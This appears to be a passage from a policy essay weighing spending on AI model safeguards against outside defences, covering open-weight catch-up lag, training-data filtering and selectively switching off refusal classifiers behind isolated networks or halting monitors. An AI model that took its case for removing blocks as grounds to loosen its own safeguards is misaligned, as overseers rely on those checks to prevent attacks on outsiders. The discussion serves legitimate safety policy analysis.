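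In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argues that making open-weight models safer may be the most important use of safeguards research. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that trained-in guardrails offer little or no defence once people can fine-tune a model. Both can be right if the research goes into filtering training data rather than training models to refuse. In October, AISI found that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable after fine-tuning.

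Developers also have a selfish reason to care about each other's safeguards. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring heavy-handed regulation of the whole industry. It also argues that laboratories should take conventional terrorism, such as shootings and bombings, about as seriously as chemical and biological weapons. This advice makes sense for safeguards in particular, because a lone attacker with an ordinary weapon needs less help from a model and may use whichever one is on his phone.

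### When to move money to outside defences

The novices' example gives a rough way to compare the two kinds of spending. If a laboratory releases one new frontier model a year and open-weight models catch up after four months, its safeguards prevent about 78 of the year's 368 attacks. Outside defences bought with the same money would have to stop 21% of attacks to do as well. They would have to stop 37% if open-weight models took seven months to catch up, and 5% if they took one month.

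A lag that stayed near one month would therefore justify moving a good deal of money. One strong open-weight release wouldn't be enough to show that the lag had stayed that short. The estimate of the lag should also include closed models that only selected organisations can use, since safeguards may be keeping those abilities from everyone else.

Evidence about attackers would be more useful than another benchmark. If the price of resold accounts with closed models collapsed while AI-assisted crime kept growing, attackers would probably have found an equally good alternative. Examining seized computers could confirm this. If most novice attackers had a capable private model, or a subscription to one that nobody monitored, safeguards on closed models would be preventing little of that crime.

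Defenders must also be able to use the money. With thousands of reported flaws in open-source software still unfixed, another grant for finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog. Paying maintainers to write fixes, or suppliers to install them automatically, would probably do more. An AI developer could try this with a few important projects and check whether they fixed flaws faster than similar projects did.

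The case for moving money from model safeguards to outside defences is strongest in cybersecurity, where fixes can spread quickly. In biology, outside defences take years to build, so a laboratory that cut its safeguards to fund them would remove protection long before the replacement was ready.

Even in cybersecurity, a laboratory should cut safeguards selectively. The first candidates are blocks on tasks that GLM-5.3 already does well, especially blocks that often interrupt defenders. A good example is the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June to prevent a demonstration that its much smaller Haiku model could also write. Before switching off such a block for agents, the laboratory would need another way to stop them from attacking outsiders, such as an isolated network or a monitor that can halt the work immediately. The laboratory should maintain its spending on resisting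 hijacked instructions, protecting vulnerable users and training models to behave well, because giving criminals a better model does not reduce those harms.
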